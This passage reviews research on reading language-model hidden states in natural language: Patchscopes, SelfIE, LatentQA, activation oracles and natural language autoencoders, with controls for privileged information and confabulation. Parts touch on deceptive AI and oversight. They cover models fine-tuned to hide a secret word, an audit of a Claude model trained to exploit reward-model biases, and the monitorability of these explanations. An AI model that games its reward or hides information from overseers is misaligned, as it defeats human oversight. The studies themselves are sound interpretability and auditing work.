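Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the procedure for 200 well-known and 200 obscure subjects and measured the word overlap between the descriptions and Wikipedia's. Overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined, possibly because of placeholder contamination. It was much lower for obscure subjects, which could mean that the model never resolved the names or that it resolved them but had no information about the subjects.

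A larger reading model can help. When Vicuna 13B described states from Vicuna 7B, using a learned map between the two, its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model's descriptions of its own states. In the Pythia family, the 6.9B model did better at this task than the 12B model, and using the larger model as the reader helped less. The gain with Vicuna is ambiguous, because a larger model has learned more facts about famous people and can write a better description from the same state.

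### Repairing two-step answers

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried to correct failures on two-step questions. Vicuna 13B might correctly answer separate questions about who created Visual Basic Script and who runs Microsoft, but fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The state at the end of this prompt should represent Microsoft. The researchers replaced the state at the last token of "The current CEO of" with this one, so that the model could continue as if the prompt had named the company.

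On 46 questions for which Vicuna knew both steps separately, this gave the right answer in 50% of cases, compared with 19.57% for the unmodified model and 35.71% for a chain-of-thought prompt ("Let's think step by step"). Ghandeharioun and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and caution against comparing it directly with chain of thought, because they knew how each question was built and therefore where to patch. The scoring also favours the patch. An answer counted if any combination of source and insertion layer produced it, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations. The chain-of-thought runs had only 20 tokens, hardly enough to write out any steps. No whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives 35.71%, so that baseline may have used a different set of questions. The experiment does show that a state at the end of the description can sometimes stand in for the company's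 name.

### SelfIE and the state of a text game

SelfIE prompts the model for an open-ended summary instead of a particular attribute. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a model trained to answer user messages. At layer 3, they overwrote all five placeholders in the user's message with the same hidden state, and the model then summarized that state as if it were the message.

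The relevancy score, with which Chen and colleagues measure how much each word of the summary depends on the state, is a difference between two probabilities:

P(word | prompt, earlier words, inserted state) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

In "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the words "tourist attraction" should score low if the model would have written them after "Mount Everest is a popular" even without the inserted state. But a word can also score low when the state does encode it. "Everest" is already likely after "Mount", so it could score lower than "Mount" even if the state encodes the whole name. A word can also score high when the state does not encode it. If a state encodes only Mars and the reading model answers "red", then "red" scores high because the model would not have written it without the inserted state.

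Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games, to create 3,400 test passages. Each passage describes a series of actions and the condition of various objects. The researchers took the hidden state at the last mention of one object and had the reading model choose between a true and a false description of its condition. The model cannot recall the answer from general knowledge, as it might a company's CEO, so this is a stricter test of what the hidden state carries than the attribute tasks.

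SelfIE chose correctly in 60 to 80% of cases, with better results for states from later layers. Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60 to 80% of the information about the object, but guessing between two options would give 50%, so 60% is a weak result and 80% a moderately good one. A linear probe trained on 100 of the 9,500 available examples did about as well. SelfIE has the advantage of needing no training examples, but 100 is not many.

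The 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat did worse than the 70B version, mainly because they did not follow the instructions. They gave an answer other than the two options in 27% and 18% of cases, respectively, compared with 4% for the 70B model. Without those cases, their accuracy was similar to the 70B model's. A low score can therefore reflect a poor reading model even when the hidden state contains the answer.

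Chen and colleagues also tested SelfIE's descriptions by using them to edit the model. They instructed LLaMA to value humans above aliens, then changed layer 6 so that it produced a state that SelfIE described in terms of equality. In 100 new scenarios, the share of answers that gave both species equal priority rose from 0% to 96%. When they used randomly chosen states for the edit, the share reached only 1%. In this case, at least, the description matched the state's effect on the model's behaviour.

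## Tests of whether a description comes from the hidden state

A reading model can extract only the country from a hidden state and supply the country's largest city from its own knowledge. Its answer then reveals nothing about the inspected model beyond the input text. Accuracy alone can't show whether this has happened, so researchers have built controls that look for *privileged information*, which is in the inspected model's internals but not available from its input.

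### Answering from the text alone

The simplest control gives the reading model the original text instead of the hidden state. If the model answers just as well, the task doesn't require the state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to six attribute tasks of the kind used to test Patchscopes, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the inspected and the reading model.

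They also tested a reading model trained with LatentQA, a method Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. Its training data come from conversations in which an instruction makes the assistant behave in a particular way, such as talking like a pirate. A copy of the model receives the hidden states from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the known answer. This copy reads the states of all tokens at one layer, whereas a Patchscope reads a single state.

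Another control tests whether the states contain enough of the input text to explain the scores. Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the text from the states at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | Original text | LatentQA reader | Text rebuilt from all states | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from one state |
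|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food from country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

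On average, the LatentQA reader did no better than an untrained model that saw only the text, and Patchscopes did much worse. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 0.68, the LatentQA reader 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The LatentQA reader beat the text-only model on both athlete tasks. This could reflect a small amount of privileged information, but the text-only model also tends to write long answers, and only the first 20 tokens count.

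When Li and colleagues allowed Patchscopes only one attempt instead of one per layer, its average score fell to about 0.1, and text rebuilt from a single state did better on five of the six tasks. These results show that the reading models could work by reconstructing the text, but don't prove that they do. High scores on these tasks are therefore not evidence of privileged information.

### People that only one model knows

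A stricter control uses facts the reading model has never seen. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned the inspected model on biographies of these people. They then ran the inspected model on prompts about a person and asked the reading model for that person's attributes.

In one version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit the names, and the LatentQA reader got the country right in 72% of cases. But the text alone gave 36%, since many names suggest a country. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, the reader's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The inspected model had learned only the shuffled attributes, but the reader's answers matched the original ones better, so they were apparently based on the names. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes,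 both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

The zeros are weaker evidence against the reading methods than they seem, because a reading model can hardly write the name of an invented food it has never encountered, even if the hidden state encodes it. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its foods and countries are real. The LatentQA reader scored between 0 and 8% on that version. Patchscopes reached 24% on sports and 27% on board games, but it again had many attempts, and there are few common sports and games to choose from.

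The hidden states may also contain little information to extract. Li and colleagues used a larger set of invented people, with at most ten options per attribute. They trained a probe on some of the people and tested it on the rest, where it got only 18 to 38% right. A LatentQA reader that had itself learned the invented facts did about as well, with 15 to 33%.

Li and colleagues then reversed the set-up, so that only the reading model had information about the people. An accurate description of what the inspected model contained should therefore include none of their attributes. The LatentQA reader still gave the right attribute in 12 to 45% of cases, and Patchscopes in 24 to 50%. Guessing among a few options could explain the lower scores, but probably not 45% in a single attempt. The reading model evidently got the person's name from the hidden state and the attribute from its own weights.

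These experiments used only 8-billion-parameter models and mostly question answering, though Li and colleagues report the same trends on a few other tasks. Larger reading models might follow the hidden state more closely, but they also contain more knowledge, so they could add more information that did not come from the state.

Using an unrelated model as the reader would also keep the two models' knowledge apart, but so far this hardly works. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's states, it reached 0 to 20% accuracy on the six attribute tasks, while Llama reached 41 to 84% reading its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to architecture, because a model already computes in the coordinates of its own states and another model has to translate them. A model's higher accuracy on its own states is therefore not evidence that it can introspect.

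### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to make trained readers more general by training them on more varied tasks. To the LatentQA data they added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets and a task in which the model predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the given states. The full set has about a million examples. They also changed how the state enters the reading model. Instead of overwriting the placeholder's vector h, they add the inspected state v to it, rescaled to the same length:

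h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

They train each oracle on the states of an ordinary model and then apply it, unchanged, to copies that have since learned something new. They use this setup to respond directly to Li and colleagues, with a version of PersonaQA that has shuffled attributes and prompts containing only the person's name. On open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained Patchscope and about 14% for the full oracle, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Since neither the text nor the oracle's training contained the facts, the oracles seem to extract some privileged information. But they recover only a small part of what the inspected models know, since those models correctly answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

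Another test uses the game Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues took 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same game to control for text reconstruction. The user's message and the chat template are identical for models with different secret words, so a reading model that only reconstructs this text cannot identify the secret word. The control is weaker for states taken after the model has started to give hints.

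Oracles also fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems, and its improved training made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the states of a word-hiding model made it worse at naming the hidden word, though they had expected it to become a specialist in that model. In the setting with the largest effect, the ordinary oracle named the word in 94% of cases, oracles trained on models with other secret words in 71%, and oracles trained on a model with the same word in 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

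*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles and found that their stated confidence gave no useful signal of whether an answer was right. The oracles named the secret word correctly in 17 to 65% of samples, and one reported 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, the right answer came up in 75% of samples and the wrong one in only 10%. Agreement between samples was the best-calibrated measure of confidence for free-text answers. If the user can list the possible answers in advance, scoring each one directly works even better.

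Part of the problem is that a question itself suggests what a plausible answer is. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) therefore has the reading model write out the hidden state's content before any question is given, and a model then answers from that text. Users can inspect this text, but the reading model can still add its own knowledge when writing it.

### Natural language autoencoders

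Natural language autoencoders also work without a question, and they need no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the inspected model together. The verbalizer V receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R receives only the description and has to produce the original state. Both are trained to minimize the average squared error:

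L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is sampled from V(h)

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor gets closer to h from its description. This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the input text, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from that style.

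They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A description that ignored the state could not score this well, but one that mostly repeated the input text might, so the score doesn't resolve Li and colleagues' objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do see some verbatim quotation, though the descriptions can't copy the whole input because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that good reconstruction shows a description contains enough information to identify the state, but the description can still be wrong about what the state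 does.

Editing the descriptions gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the state at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's state. The rhyme changed about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. They acknowledge that the vector may simply promote the word "mouse".

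A second edit avoids this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more likely, although the edit didn't name any number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result supports a weaker conclusion, because the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state affects the choice, but it remains open whether the state is a belief.

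*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control where the target word appears in no input text. It combines the states of several words into a vector that should represent the missing word of an analogy. When the state of the analogy's third word never produced the target alone, 77 to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still named the target.

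The autoencoders have also been useful in audits. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched for, and found, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

In a more controlled test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Agents with an autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. They did not find significantly more of the individual behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

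The verbalizer began as a copy of the inspected model, so its weights also contained the documents about reward-model biases. It could have recalled them itself, as in Li and colleagues' reversed experiment. However, autoencoders for a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. This is evidence against pure recall, because the choice of layer should matter less if the verbalizer's memory were the only source.

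### False claims in the descriptions

Many specific claims in these descriptions are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a language model split descriptions into single claims and checked each against the source text. Across four autoencoders released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

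Another model, given only the same descriptions, answered 79 to 86% of classification questions about the text correctly and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that claims about a text's theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and that claims that recur at several tokens are more often true.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models and found that as reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful but also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the range of states it could refer to, instead of for predicting a single state. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation without eliminating it.

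A small edit to a description barely changes the reconstruction, which helps explain why training tolerates false details. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) compared pairs of descriptions using the reconstructor of one released autoencoder, and counted the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real state as the winner. The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of states from other conversations, but only 56 to 64% of comparisons with fluent copies in which one, two or four claims had been made false.

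With a single false claim, the figure was 60% across 35 conversations, and the confidence interval included chance. In one case, the false copy differed only by one word, "copyright" instead of "trademark". One-token edits rotated the reconstructed vector by about 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true state.

Denamganaï tested only claims that can be checked against the conversation, so the result doesn't cover claims about a model's plans or intentions. The test also assumes that the original description is true. The autoencoder in the test reads Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found no support for 93% of the claims made by the released autoencoder for that model. If a claim was already false before the edit, neither version was true, and the reconstructor's near-chance score is less surprising.

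Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also tested an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims one at a time and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the state contains. In small synthetic models, where the true content was known exactly, Dingeto found private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. An independently trained reconstructor could not use most of these codes.

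### Descriptions that beat the text

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) responds most directly to Li and colleagues' text-only baseline. Bazzani and Mossing chose three attributes that Qwen3-8B might use to predict text but cannot easily report: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B guessed each attribute either from the text or from descriptions of its own hidden states. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

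This is evidence that the states contain inferences the model does not state when asked. A stronger model can still make these inferences from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 guessed all three attributes much better from the text alone. Some of the advantage could therefore come from a verbalizer that recovers parts of the text and has learned to comment on them more skilfully than Qwen3-8B does.

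Bazzani and Mossing also improved the autoencoder. Their version reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions instead of a single state, and a short final stage of training rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. It did better on most of their tests, and its claims about the text became substantially more accurate. It did not get better at identifying writers' ages or recognizing when a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite another 2026 study in which several methods, including autoencoders, were no better at predicting the effect of changes to a prompt than predictions made from the transcript alone.

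Longer training did not reliably help. All scores rose steeply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By step 500, the descriptions had become better at revealing secret words but worse at naming the period of a book and the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. The descriptions may gradually lose information that helps an auditor but not the reconstructor. Rewarding true claims throughout training led to fewer false claims, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For a text announcing a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one rewarded for true claims throughout training named no university and described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting".
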